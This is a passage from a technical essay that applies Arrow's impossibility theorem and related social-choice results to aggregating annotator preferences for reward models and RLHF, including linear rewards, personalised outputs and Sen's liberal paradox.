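Kalai and colleagues used this rule to show that the domain is Arrow-consistent. With an even number of annotators, the rule must consistently use either the lower or the higher of the two middle weights. Bossert and Weymark studied such rules further in *Generalized median social welfare functions* (1993), where the social ranking must itself come from positive weights. That requirement would suit a developer who wants a simple reward model, because the median weight already defines one.

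Averaging the weights instead violates IIA. The average weight in the table is 0.53, which gives the ranking B, A, C. Suppose the three weights change to 0.02, 0.48 and 0.58. Each annotator still ranks the three outputs as before, but the average is now 0.36 and the social ranking becomes C, B, A.

The median rule relies on annotators ranking outputs by a weighted sum of their scores. If D, which scores 4 on both features, replaces B, no positive weights put D first, because it beats A only if the weight on helpfulness is below 0.29 and C only if it is above 0.62. However, an annotator who judges an output mainly by its weaker score would put D first, since D's lower score is 4, compared with 2 for A and 1 for C. Economists often assume only that preferences are continuous, that higher scores are better, and that a mix of two outputs' scores is never worse than the worse output. A, C and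 D then form a free triple, and Le Breton and Weymark sketch a proof that this larger domain is saturating even with two features. Allowing annotators to favor balanced outputs is therefore enough to bring back Arrow's impossibility.

### Three or more features

Adding a third feature brings the impossibility back even if preferences are linear. Suppose three annotators each put a weight of 0.8 on a different feature and 0.1 on each of the other two:

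| Main feature | A (3, 2, 1) | B (1, 3, 2) | C (2, 1, 3) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | A, C, B |
| Second | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | B, A, C |
| Third | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | C, B, A |

B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each by two votes to one. There is no longer a median annotator, because the weights don't lie along a line.

A majority cycle shows only that majority voting fails, but a free triple would show that every other rule fails too. A, B and C form a free triple. Each output's scores add up to 6, so an annotator who weights them equally is indifferent among all three, and small changes to those weights produce each of the other 12 orderings.

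The same geometry explains why three features differ from two. Suppose each of two outputs scores higher than the other on some feature. Then some positive weights make them tie. With two features, all outputs that tie with them under those weights lie on the line through both. An annotator who is indifferent between two outputs on a line is indifferent among all outputs on that line, so three of them can't form a free triple. With three features, the outputs that tie fill a plane, and any output in that plane but off the line through the original two forms a free triple with them. Planes for different weights can share pairs of outputs, and these shared pairs link the triples into chains. Kalai and colleagues proved that the domain is saturating for three or more features, so any rule that satisfies IIA and Weak Pareto has a dictator.

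The result assumes that every combination of non-negative scores is a possible output, so there are infinitely many outputs. A developer with a finite list would need to check that list directly. A, B and C alone are enough to force a dictator, but other lists contain no free triple. For example, if the third score always equals the second, there are effectively only two features, and the median rule still works.

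### Rewards that are linear in an embedding

People may agree that more helpfulness is better, but they have no such shared view of whether higher values of a neural network's internal features are better. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) describes every output by a list of numbers, its feature vector, and every annotator by a list of weights, which may be positive or negative. The annotator's reward for an output is the weighted sum of its features. This resembles the usual design of a reward model, in which a network turns the prompt and response into an embedding (a long list of numbers) and a final layer takes their weighted sum, using learned weights. If the embedding is fixed, the reward is linear in it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that whenever linear functions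 can represent people's utilities, alignment is an instance of the aggregation problem that Ge and colleagues set up.

Linear rewards rule out many rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three outputs whose single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. Reversing the weight's sign reverses the ranking, so only two of the six strict rankings are possible. They add that most rankings are impossible whenever the number of outputs exceeds the number of features by more than one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) therefore compares linear preferences over a fixed embedding to the restricted domains of social choice theory.

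This restriction does not avoid Arrow's theorem. The following argument is derived from the definition of a free triple and is not a published theorem about reward models. Let x, y and z be three outputs whose feature vectors do not lie on one line. The difference between the vectors of x and z and the difference between those of y and z are then not multiples of each other. So for any two numbers s and t, some weights make the reward of x exceed that of z by s and the reward of y exceed that of z by t. Choosing s = 2 and t = 1 gives the ranking x, y, z, and choosing s = t = 0 makes all three tie. Other choices give the remaining 11 orderings. So if annotators may have any weights, every three outputs whose feature vectors do not lie on one line form a free triple.

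If all outputs have different feature vectors and do not all lie on one line, these triples also connect any two pairs of outputs. Two pairs that share an output, {x, y} and {x, v}, are connected directly by the free triple {x, y, v} if x, y and v are not on one line. If they are, some output p lies off that line, and the free triples {x, y, p} and {x, p, v} connect the pairs. Two pairs with no output in common, such as {x, y} and {u, v}, are connected through {y, u}, which shares an output with each. The domain is therefore saturating, so any rule that satisfies IIA and Weak Pareto has a dictator as long as annotators' weights can vary independently.

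Unlike the theorem for positive weights, this argument works for any finite list of at least three outputs that are not all on one line. It also covers the case without ties, which Ge and colleagues assume, because Arrow's theorem still holds when nobody is indifferent. They also require the collective ranking to be linear, but this only reduces the number of available rules.

The size of a domain is again a poor guide to whether it forces a dictator. Suppose annotators rank ten outputs by a weighted sum of two features, and no two pairs of outputs differ in the same direction. As an annotator's weights rotate through a full circle, each of the 45 pairs changes order twice, which gives 90 strict rankings out of more than 3.6 million. With single-peaked preferences, the worst output is always at one end of the scale, the next worst is at one end of what remains, and so on, which gives 2⁹ =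 512 strict rankings. The linear domain has fewer than a fifth as many rankings as the single-peaked domain, but it forces a dictator, while the single-peaked domain allows majority voting.

An embedding usually has far more than two features, so its outputs will almost never all lie on one line. The assumption that annotators may have any weights is more doubtful. If everyone agreed on the sign of some weights, or if their weights varied along only one line, fewer orderings would be possible. Whether fitted reward models satisfy Weak Pareto and similar conditions in practice depends on the fitting method.

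### Preferences that add up over parts

Many outputs have separate parts. A developer might choose a chatbot's tone, the length of its replies and how often it asks clarifying questions, with each combination counting as one alternative. A person's preferences are *additively separable* if the person assigns a value to each option for each part and ranks the combinations by the sum of these values.

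Le Breton and Weymark show that this leaves every triple free if there are at least two parts with at least two options each and people may assign any values to the options. For example, if x, y and z all differ on some part, an annotator who cares only about that part can rank x above y above z. If there is no such part, two parts may be enough. Suppose x and y share an option in one part that z lacks, and x and z share an option in another part that y lacks. An annotator who values the first option at 2, the second at 1 and all others at zero gives x a total of 3, y a total of 2 and z a total of 1. This argument also works with finitely many alternatives.

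The result closes the gap in Mishra's argument about RLHF, where rewards add up over steps. In the earlier example with two openings and two follow-ups, this additivity allows only 17 of the 75 orderings of the four segments. But any three segments still form a free triple, so the impossibility holds if each reinforcer can assign any reward to any step.

Agreement about the direction of each value does surprisingly little to avoid Arrow's result. Suppose a summary may include any of four or more facts, and each annotator gives every fact an importance of zero or more and prefers the summary with the greater total, so an extra fact never makes a summary worse. This domain isn't saturating, because when two summaries differ only by one added fact, an annotator can only prefer the longer one or be indifferent. But Lainé, Le Breton and Trannoy proved in 1986, in work on ranking events by probability,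 that IIA and Weak Pareto still give one person almost complete control. The social ranking must follow all her preferences, except that it need not follow a preference for a summary with a single fact over one with all the other facts.

### Ideal points in two or more dimensions

Political scientists often describe voters by an *ideal point* in a space of issues and assume that they prefer whatever is closer to it. On a single scale, such preferences are single-peaked, so majority voting works. The question about the medicine shows what happens with two. Give each response a score for caution and a score for length, so that x is at (2, 2), y at (5, 8) and z at (8, 2):

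| Annotator | Ideal point | Distance to x | Distance to y | Distance to z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5) | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5.8 | x, y, z |
| 2 | (7, 6) | 6.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 | y, z, x |
| 3 | (6, 2) | 4.0 | 6.1 | 2.0 | z, x, y |

These are the same rankings that produced the original cycle, and none of the annotators has an odd preference.

Any three points not on one line lie on a circle. Here its centre is (5, 4.25), which is 3.75 from each response. An annotator with that ideal point is indifferent among all three, and moving the point slightly in different directions produces each of the other 12 orderings. The three responses are therefore a free triple. If ideal points may lie anywhere in the plane, the same is true of any three responses not on one line. The chains used for embeddings then make the domain saturating, even for a finite list.

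The published theorems usually assume that every ideal point is itself a possible alternative. If the scales have limits, the centre of the circle through three responses may fall outside those limits, and the three responses may then not be free. Kim Border proved the impossibility in 1984 for a space without limits. Ehlers and Storcken extended it to bounded spaces, such as two scales from 0 to 10, as long as every point within the limits is a possible alternative. Their theorem requires the space to have at least two dimensions and to be convex, meaning it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. These theorems therefore need infinitely many alternatives.

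Majority voting does badly in such spaces. Barberà and colleagues describe "chaos theorems" in political science, which show that we should expect cycles unless preferences meet very restrictive conditions.

### Lotteries over responses

A language model normally samples its response, so for any one prompt a policy is a lottery that gives each response a probability. Under expected utility theory, each annotator assigns a utility to every response and ranks lotteries by their average utility. This is a linear preference in which the probabilities are the features and the utilities are the weights. Utilities can have either sign, so by the earlier argument three lotteries form a free triple exactly when they do not lie on one line. With only three responses, an annotator who is indifferent among three such lotteries must be indifferent among all lotteries, so the domain has to allow complete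 indifference.

Le Breton proved in 1986 that the domain of expected-utility preferences over all lotteries is saturating if there are at least three responses. With only two responses, each person has three possible orderings of the lotteries (the first response is better, the second is better, or they are equal), and a majority vote between the two responses determines the ranking.

A developer who settles the medicine cycle by choosing among x, y and z at random must still choose the probabilities, which requires comparing lotteries. If annotators may have any utilities, no rule can rank all the lotteries without violating one of Arrow's conditions. Narrower families of preferences over lotteries permit aggregation, but they must exclude many expected-utility preferences.

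### How small a consistent domain has to be

Real annotators' preferences will fit the families above only approximately. In *Social welfare functions on restricted economic domains* (1991), the economist James Redekop asked what happens if we know only a few general properties of preferences. He concluded that Arrow's impossibility holds under all but the most drastic reductions of the domain.

Redekop's alternatives are all combinations of non-negative scores on two or more features. Preferences are continuous, and everyone prefers an output that scores higher on every feature. Redekop measures variety with an imaginary questionnaire that asks for strict preferences between a finite number of pairs of outputs. A set of preferences is small, or *nowhere dense*, if any initial answers can be followed by further answers that show the person's preferences are outside the set. Redekop proved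 that when everyone has the same set of admissible preferences and each person's preferences vary independently, the domain can be Arrow-consistent only if this set is nowhere dense.

Suppose a developer asks annotators a thousand questions and keeps only those who give exactly the same answers. If the only other restrictions on their preferences are that they be continuous and favor higher scores, any rule that satisfies IIA and Weak Pareto still has a dictator.

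The proof uses outputs with nearly identical scores, so by continuity any given annotator's utilities for them are nearly equal. If none of three such outputs is at least as good as another on every feature, a tiny change to the annotator's utility function can put them in any strict order without changing any answer on the questionnaire. Arrow's theorem therefore gives a dictator over each small region of outputs, and because the regions overlap, the dictator is again the same person everywhere.

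This makes the two-feature escape from the impossibility look fragile. The median rule works when annotators' preferences are exactly linear, but answers to a finite set of comparison questions cannot show that they are. If the developer knows only that those answers fit some positive weights, nonlinear preferences remain possible and the impossibility returns.

Redekop later obtained similar results within narrower families. With three or more features, a domain of linear preferences with positive weights, or of ideal-point preferences, can be Arrow-consistent only if it is a small part of its family. If every annotator's weight on each of the three features is between 0.32 and 0.35, the annotators weigh the features almost identically, yet they can still rank the outputs A, B and C from the three-feature example in all 13 ways.

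A small domain can still be inconsistent. For example, the continuous, increasing preferences with a taste for balanced scores are nowhere dense among all continuous, increasing preferences, but they are saturating and therefore inconsistent. A topologically small set may also be realistic, since annotators may have a common reason for valuing outputs in a particular way.

Another of Redekop's theorems doesn't require people's preferences to vary independently. Roughly, it is enough that whenever a profile is possible, all sufficiently similar profiles are possible too, as they would be if the developer could not measure preferences exactly. The impossibility may therefore still hold when annotators influence each other.

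These results need infinitely many alternatives, because the proof depends on outputs that are arbitrarily close together. With a finite list, a long enough questionnaire can determine each annotator's whole ranking. For six responses without ties, this takes at most 15 comparisons.

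## Personalised outputs: selfish preferences and supersaturating domains

In the cases so far, everyone had to accept the same output or the same model. But a chatbot could answer Ana briefly and Ben at length. If neither minds what the other receives and every combination of outputs is possible, they have little to disagree about when the developer only has to choose one combination. Arrow's impossibility still applies when the developer has to rank all the combinations, although the proof needs some extra steps.

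### Lists with one entry per user

Let X₁ be the set of outputs Ana could receive, X₂ the set Ben could receive, and so on. An alternative is now a list with one output for each user. If every combination is possible, the lists form a *product set*, X = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ. A user's preferences over lists are *selfish* if they depend only on that user's own output. Ana is then indifferent between any two lists that give her the same output, even if they give Ben different outputs.

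Arrow had already considered such preferences. Ritz (1981), in *Restricted Domains, Arrow Social Welfare Functions and Noncorruptible and Nonmanipulable Social Choice*, recalls that Arrow distinguished people's "tastes", which concern their own consumption, from their "values", which add general standards of fairness. Arrow concluded that the impossibility remains even if people rank by taste alone. But he relied on the faulty first version of his theorem, which required only one free triple, so the question was still open after Blau found the mistake.

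The theorem for common saturating domains does not apply here, because a selfish domain is never common unless everyone is always indifferent among everything. If two lists give Ana the same output but give Ben different ones, Ana must be indifferent between the lists, while Ben may strictly prefer one. Their admissible rankings of the lists therefore differ, even if Ana and Ben have the same tastes in outputs.

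The weaker theorem for saturating domains still applies. Under it, one user is a dictator on every nontrivial pair, but to use it we must find chains of free triples that work for all users at once. A pair of lists is nontrivial only if each user can rank their own two entries in more than one way, and three lists form a free triple only if each user can rank their own three entries in any order.

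### Chains of equal length

Suppose Ana and Ben each have four possible outputs, a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, and may rank their own in any way. We want to connect the lists (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) to the lists (a₂, b₃) and (a₃, b₄). Ana's chain needs only one step, from {a₁, a₂} to {a₂, a₃}, while Ben's needs two, from {b₁, b₂} through {b₂, b₃} to {b₃, b₄}. The two chains must have the same number of steps because each list contains an output for each user.

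Bordes and Le Breton (1989), in *Arrovian theorems with private alternatives domains and selfish individuals*, introduced a condition that makes this possible. A domain is *supersaturating* if each person's set of preferences is saturating and, for every pair {x, y} that is nontrivial for that person, there are two other alternatives u and v such that {x, y, u}, {x, y, v}, {x, u, v} and {y, u, v} are all free triples for that person. With selfish preferences, it is enough to check the condition for each user's own outputs.

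The extra alternatives let us lengthen a chain by sending it round a loop. A loop of three steps goes from {x, y} to {y, u}, then to {u, x} and back to {x, y}. A loop of four steps goes through {y, u}, {u, v} and {v, x}. In the example, adding a four-step loop to Ana's chain and a three-step loop to Ben's gives each of them five steps:

| List | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
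| Ana's output | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
| Ben's output | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ |

Any three neighbouring lists contain three different outputs for Ana and three for Ben, so they form a free triple.

The same method works for other gaps. If the gap is two steps, we add two three-step loops to the shorter chain and one four-step loop to the longer one. If it is three steps, we add one three-step loop to the shorter chain, and repeating that loop reduces any larger gap to three steps or fewer. We can then match the remaining users' chains to the first two, one at a time. A selfish supersaturating domain on a product set is therefore saturating, and under any rule that satisfies IIA and Weak Pareto, one person decides every pair of lists that is nontrivial for everybody.

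That conclusion doesn't extend to two lists that give even one user the same output, because such a pair is trivial and the theorem doesn't apply to trivial pairs. For example, if a developer with a thousand users changes the output of one user, the other 999 receive what they had before, so the old and new lists form a trivial pair.

### A user who gets no service

Kim Border showed in 1983 that the trivial pairs can matter. Suppose an output consists of amounts of two services, such as computing time and checks by a human expert. Users always want more of either service, and their preferences are continuous and favour a balance of the two, as in the earlier case of two scored features. This domain is supersaturating, and it includes the zero bundle, an output in which a user gets neither service.

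Border adapted an idea of Blau's, and Le Breton and Weymark give his rule for two people. It sorts the lists into four classes and places every list in a higher class above every list in a lower one:

| Class, from highest to lowest | Who decides the order within it |
|---|---|
| Both users get some service | Ben |
| Only Ana gets some | Ana |
| Only Ben gets some | Ben |
| Neither gets any | Nobody, since there is only one such list |

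The rule satisfies IIA because the order of the classes is fixed and only one person's preferences matter within each. It satisfies Weak Pareto because the social ranking always agrees with at least one of the two users. Ben isn't a dictator, because the rule ranks any list in which only Ana gets service above any list in which only Ben does, and he prefers the opposite.

Yet Ben decides everything as long as both users get some service. The rule can also fail to identify a best list. If the total amounts are fixed, moving service from Ana to Ben is an improvement as long as Ana keeps some, but taking all of it drops the list into a lower class. Every division in the top class can therefore be improved. The economist Donald Campbell proved that, with these preferences, any rule that satisfies IIA and Weak Pareto and finds a best list in every closed and bounded set of lists has a dictator.

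To rule out Border's escape, Bordes and Le Breton added a condition about pairs that a person always ranks in the same strict order. A supersaturating domain is *hypersaturating* if each such pair {x, y} has a third alternative z that forms a nontrivial pair with both x and y, and the person can rank z between them. For example, everyone prefers three units of each service to two units of each. A user who values the two services equally would rank an output with four units of computing time and one expert check between these, because its total is 5 and theirs are 6 and 4. No output can serve as z when x or y is the zero bundle, because every user ranks every other output above zero.

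On a hypersaturating selfish domain, the person who decides the nontrivial pairs also decides the trivial ones. Suppose Ben is that person and prefers list x to list y. For each user, we choose an output that forms a nontrivial pair with each of the user's entries in x and y, and that the user can rank between those entries without changing their preference between x and y. These outputs make up a third list, z. Ben decides {x, z} and {z, y} because both are nontrivial, so x is socially above y by the same argument as under the stronger saturation condition described earlier.

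Removing the zero bundle from every user's options makes Border's domain hypersaturating, so any aggregation rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must be dictatorial. Guaranteeing everyone some service, which most people would consider an improvement, therefore restores the impossibility result.

### Two users with a few outputs each

Whether these theorems apply depends on how many outputs a user has. The cases of two and three outputs below rest on short arguments from the definitions, not on published theorems.

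If every user has two possible outputs, a fair rule exists. It gives each list one point for every user who receives the output they strictly prefer, and ranks the lists by their total points. The ranking is transitive because it follows a numerical score. The difference in points between two lists depends only on how users rank their entries in those lists, so IIA holds. The rule also satisfies weak Pareto and treats all users alike. A developer who only lets users choose between formal and informal replies could rank every combination this way.

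If Ana and Ben each have three possible outputs, there are nine lists. Write (2, 3) for the list that gives Ana her second output and Ben his third. A free triple must use all three of Ana's outputs and all three of Ben's, so there are six free triples. Every nontrivial pair lies in exactly one of them. For instance, the only one containing (1, 1) and (2, 2) has (3, 3) as its third list. No chain therefore leads from one triple to another, so the domain is neither saturating nor supersaturating.

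Even so, it forces a dictator. Arrow's theorem gives each free triple its own decider. Suppose that Ana decides {(1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3)} and Ben decides {(1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2)}. Because the two triples share only one list, the theorem alone would allow them to have different deciders. But Ben's power extends beyond his triple. Consider a profile in which he ranks his outputs 3, 1, 2 and Ana prefers her first output to her second. Then (2, 3) is socially above (1, 1) because Ben decides that pair, and (1, 1) is above (2, 2) by Weak Pareto, so (2, 3) is above (2, 2). Ana is always indifferent between these last two lists, so by IIA Ben decides between them in every profile.

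Now suppose Ana prefers her second output to her first, and Ben ranks his outputs 1, 3, 2. Ana's preference puts (2, 2) above (1, 1), and Ben's puts (1, 1) above (2, 3) and (2, 3) above (2, 2). This is a cycle, so Ana and Ben can't both have the power we gave them. The same argument, with the users' names exchanged or the outputs renumbered, works for any two triples that share a list, and such overlaps connect all six triples. One person therefore decides every triple. By the argument that extended Ben's power, this person also decides between lists that give the other user the same output, and so is a dictator.

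When there are two or more users with four outputs each, the published theorem is enough. For any two of a user's outputs, the other two serve as u and v. Nobody has a fixed strict ranking of any two outputs, so the extra requirement for a hypersaturating domain holds, and any rule that satisfies IIA and Weak Pareto has a dictator.

*Characterization of the Private Alternatives Domains Admitting Arrow Social Welfare Functions* (1980) gives the exact conditions under which a set of selfish preferences allows a non-dictatorial rule. Whether a set allows one doesn't depend on the number of users, as long as there are at least two. According to Ritz, the paper assumes that preferences are strict and that all users have the same options, and his later work extends it to allow indifference and options that differ between users.

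### When the ranking doesn't matter

Now suppose that every combination of outputs is available. The developer can give each user their favourite output, and no user will prefer any other list. Nobody needs to weigh Ana's wishes against Ben's, because the developer can fully satisfy both.

Even a dictator would do no harm here. If the social ranking follows Ana's preferences and uses Ben's to break her ties, the list that gives both users their favourites still comes first, because Ana is indifferent among all the lists that give her her favourite and Ben's preferences decide among them. The dictatorship affects only the order of worse lists. For example, it ranks a list that gives Ana her favourite and Ben his least favourite above one that gives them both their second choice. A developer who can give both users their favourites has no reason to compare those two lists.

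Personalisation therefore avoids the impossibility when the developer can give each person a separate output at low cost and without harming others. It removes the need for a collective ranking, but does not provide a ranking rule that meets Arrow's conditions. If something prevents the developer from giving everyone their favourite, the developer must again weigh stakeholders' preferences against each other.

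### Scarce resources

Arrow's conditions can all be satisfied when the outputs divide a single scarce resource. Bordes and colleagues observe that when people divide one good, such as a cake, only one profile is possible, because everyone always wants a larger share. The same holds for a daily allowance of messages. IIA then has no effect, since there are no two profiles to compare. The developer could, for example, satisfy the conditions by ranking the divisions by the size of the smallest share.

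With two resources, users may disagree about how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Bordes, Campbell and Le Breton proved in 1995 that if fixed totals of at least two resources are divided so that everyone gets some of each, IIA and Weak Pareto again imply a dictator over those divisions. The preferences are the same as in Border's example. The set of divisions isn't a product set, because Ana's share limits Ben's, so the theorem about hypersaturating domains doesn't apply. With two users and exactly two resources, there are no free triples, because if Ana can rank three divisions in any order, one of them can never be last for Ben. For that case, the proof uses triples that are free for just one user and shows that they still connect.

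If all users always have identical tastes, fixing the totals does avoid the impossibility. In an example from Le Breton and Weymark, the social ranking puts the equal division first and otherwise follows one user's preferences. This user isn't a dictator, because she would always rather have more than an equal share. Weak Pareto holds because, when tastes are identical, no other division is better for everyone than the equal one. The rest of the ranking still favours one user, but a developer who needs only one division would choose the equal one. Redekop found that without fixed totals, the impossibility remains on a product set that excludes the zero bundle if the shared tastes can vary enough, because users with the same tastes can still receive different outputs.

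Some resources come in units that nobody can share. Suppose a medical chatbot refers n users to a doctor who has n appointments, one for each user. Every user cares only about their own appointment and may rank the appointments in any way. Bordes and Le Breton, who introduced supersaturating domains, proved in 1990 that no rule satisfies IIA, Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship if n is at least four.

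Three users are too few for the theorem. Write (1, 2, 3) for the assignment that gives Ana the first appointment, Ben the second and Cleo the third. The six assignments form two groups:

| Group | Assignments | Who decides the order |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1), (3, 1, 2) | Ana |
| Lower | (1, 3, 2), (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) | Ben |

Within a group, each user gets a different appointment in each assignment, so each group is a free triple and must have a decider. But any assignment from the upper group and any from the lower group give at least one user the same appointment. Weak Pareto therefore never applies between the groups, and the rule can always rank the upper group above the lower. The rule satisfies all the conditions, though Cleo has no influence except perhaps over ties.

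With more users, all the groups have the same decider. Starting from any assignment, we can repeatedly move everyone to the next appointment, and from the last to the first, until we return to the start. This gives a group of n assignments in which nobody gets the same appointment twice, so every user can rank them freely and, by Arrow's theorem, the group has a decider. Swapping the same two appointments in every assignment of a group produces another group. With five or more users, each assignment in one group forms a free triple with at least two in the other, so the two groups must have the same decider. A series of swaps can turn any assignment into any other, so one person decides every group, and further arguments show that this person also decides between assignments from different groups. The case of four users needs a separate proof.

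A dictator here has less power over others than a dictator over a shared output. If Ana dictates the ranking of assignments of four appointments, she gets her favourite appointment, but six assignments give her that appointment and she doesn't care which of them is chosen. The rule may let Ben choose next, then Cleo, as in a queue. Many people would accept a queue, particularly if the order isn't always the same. Being first can still matter a great deal if one of the appointments is urgent.

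Pairing people up raises the same problem in a simpler form. A developer can divide four annotators into two pairs in only three ways, each of which gives every annotator a different partner. If the annotators care only about their partners and may rank them freely, the three arrangements form a free triple, and Arrow's theorem applies directly.

### A shared model and effects on other people

Personalisation is usually incomplete because the users' outputs come from the same model. A change to the model's weights that improves Ana's answers may worsen Ben's, so some combinations of outputs are impossible even if neither user cares about the other's answers. The available lists then don't form a product set, and Le Breton and Weymark point out that there are no general results for sets that aren't product sets. We would have to examine the possible combinations, as with the appointments.

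Ritz studies "mixed" alternatives, which have one part that affects everyone and a separate part for each person. In his example, a group must choose a cake's flavour and how to divide it. A chatbot with one underlying model and individual settings for tone and length fits this description. Suppose the developer has three candidate models and, with everyone's settings held fixed, users may rank them in any way. These three alternatives form a free triple, so under any rule that satisfies IIA and Weak Pareto, one person decides which model is better with those settings. Letting everyone adjust the tone helps with disagreements about tone but doesn't resolve the disagreement about which model to use.

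If people care about each other's shares of Ritz's cake, the division concerns everyone, even though each person eats only one slice. Similarly, Ben may object if the chatbot gives Ana instructions for making a weapon or a convincing lie about his business, and so may a citizen who never uses the chatbot. Ben then ranks whole lists, not just his own entries, and the theorems about shared outputs become relevant again. A developer could forbid dangerous outputs for everyone and personalise the rest, but people disagree about which outputs to forbid, and that decision is also shared.

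### Rights over one's own output

Mishra approaches personal preferences through Amartya Sen's liberal paradox. Sen's theorem is about rules that choose alternatives, and it does not require them to produce a transitive ranking or satisfy IIA. A person has a right over a pair of alternatives that differ only in matters private to that person if the rule must not choose one whenever the person strictly prefers the other. *Minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each have such a right over at least one pair. Sen proved that if people may have any preferences, no rule can satisfy minimal liberalism and also never choose an alternative that everyone ranks below the same other alternative.

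Mishra illustrates this with three outputs about a political party. Output 1 calls the party fascist, output 2 denies it, and output 3 says the matter is complicated. Reinforcer A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and reinforcer B ranks them 2, 3, 1. However, these rankings do not produce a conflict. Suppose A has the right to decide between outputs 1 and 3, and B between 2 and 3. Their rights rule out outputs 1 and 3, but output 2 remains, and since B ranks it first, A and B don't both prefer any other output to it. If B instead ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3, the paradox appears. A's right rules out output 1, B's right rules out output 3, and both prefer output 1 to output 2.

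It is also hard to see why anyone should have a private right over what a shared model says. Separate outputs make the idea more natural, but they do not remove the paradox by themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive either a frank or a neutral answer about the party. Ana wants a neutral answer for herself, but she cares even more that Ben gets one. Ben wants a frank answer for himself, but he cares even more that Ana gets one. Each has the right to decide between lists that differ only in their own answer:

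| Ana's answer | Ben's answer | Why the rule cannot choose this list |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | Frank | Ana prefers a neutral answer for herself |
| Frank | Neutral | Ana prefers a neutral answer for herself |
| Neutral | Neutral | Ben prefers a frank answer for himself |
| Neutral | Frank | Both would rather exchange answers |

If Ana and Ben care only about their own answers, neither wants to exchange, and the list in the bottom row gives both what they want. More generally, if preferences are selfish and each person's protected pairs differ only in that person's own output, any finite set of lists contains one that neither rights nor unanimity rules out, even if some combinations are unavailable. If a right rules out a list, the list that replaces it makes the owner of the right better off and leaves everyone else's output unchanged. If unanimity rules out a list, the replacement makes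 everyone better off. Each replacement therefore benefits someone and makes nobody worse off, so repeated replacements can't return to an earlier list. Because the set is finite, they must end at a list that nothing rules out.

Selfish preferences thus remove Sen's paradox for rights over one's own output, but not Arrow's impossibility. Those rights apply only to pairs of lists that differ only in the holder's own output. Arrow's social ranking must also cover pairs where moving from one list to the other benefits Ana and harms Ben, and the rights don't determine how to rank these.

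This weakens Mishra's conclusion that no democratic use of RLHF can respect every user's private preferences. In one of his examples, a student doesn't want a classroom chatbot to use language the student considers racist. If the chatbot can answer each student separately, it can avoid that language for this student without changing what anyone else reads. Sen's theorem becomes an obstacle only if other people's preferences about this student's answers also count, or if the whole class must receive the same answer.

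## How varied the preferences of annotators, users and citizens are

Arrow's theorem and its successors concern every profile that a rule must be able to handle, but a dataset contains only one profile for each prompt. It can show directly whether a given rule, such as majority voting, works on the rankings people actually gave. It gives only indirect evidence on whether people like these could have given almost any rankings, in which case no rule can meet Arrow's conditions.

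### Counting the six orders

Three responses have six strict orders. A simple test of variety is to have many people rank the same three responses and count how many of the six occur. Imagine two panels of a hundred people who rank the direct answer x, the long answer y and the referral z from the medicine question:

| Order | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 90 | 30 |
| x, z, y | 2 | 5 |
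| y, x, z | 2 | 5 |
| y, z, x | 2 | 30 |
| z, x, y | 2 | 25 |
| z, y, x | 2 | 5 |

In panel A, 94 people prefer x to y, 94 prefer y to z and 94 prefer x to z, so majority voting ranks x first, y second and z third. In panel B, 60 prefer x to y, 65 prefer y to z and 60 prefer z to x, so majority voting produces a cycle.

All six orders occur in both panels. If the developer draws the next hundred people from the same population, any of them might hold any of the six, so it is reasonable to treat the three responses as a free triple for both panels. The theorem doesn't need the orderings with ties. Any rule that satisfies IIA and Weak Pareto then has a dictator over x, y and z. Majority voting works on panel A, but the theorem still applies to it because a later panel could look like panel B.

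This inference requires that the developer not know in advance who will hold which ranking, and that annotators' rankings vary independently, as the earlier theorems mostly assumed. If the same ninety people always answered x, y, z, the domain would be much smaller. A developer who recruits by quota violates the independence condition, because fixing the number of people with each opinion rules out some combinations of rankings.

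An order's absence from a sample is weaker evidence about the population than its presence, because a sample can miss orders that some people hold. An order held by 3 per cent of people has about a 5 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 100. With ten annotators, all six orders of three responses appear only about 27 per cent of the time, even if they are equally common. If one of the three responses is never ranked last, at most four orders remain and the data fit a single scale. Other missing orders do little to show that a dictator can be avoided, because a domain without free triples can still force one.

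Careless answers create the opposite problem, because people who click at random will eventually produce every possible ranking. A developer can reduce this by repeating questions, but the aggregation rule still has to handle any careless rankings that remain.

### Annotators and their guidelines

Annotators' rankings reflect developers' guidelines as well as their own preferences. The guidelines might tell them to rank every harmful response below every harmless one. If the annotators agree on which responses are harmful, they will all order each harmful-harmless pair the same way. But the impossibility still holds for any three harmless responses that they may rank freely.

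Guidelines that depend on judgement may not rule out any orders. One annotator may consider the direct answer harmful because the user might stop taking the medicine. Another may consider the referral harmful because it delays help, and a third may think the long answer will confuse people. Each ranks a different response last and can rank the other two either way, so all six orders are still possible even though everyone follows the same instruction.

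A much more detailed rubric could settle nearly every comparison between two outputs, for instance by putting accuracy first, then sources, then brevity, with an exact test for each. That would avoid the impossibility by leaving the annotators almost nothing to decide. The developer's preferences, written into the rubric, would determine the ranking.

Researchers often summarise disagreement by the agreement rate, the chance that two annotators prefer the same response from a pair. A high rate can rule out a majority cycle but not a free triple. In a cycle, each person can agree with the majority on at most two of the three pairs, because agreeing on all three would make their own ranking cyclic. Two randomly chosen annotators therefore agree less than two-thirds of the time, averaged over the three pairs, so a rate of two-thirds or more on three particular responses rules out a cycle among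 them. In panel A the rate is about 89 per cent, yet all six orders occur. An average over thousands of prompts is even less informative, because it may hide a few prompts on which people disagree sharply.

### What preference datasets record

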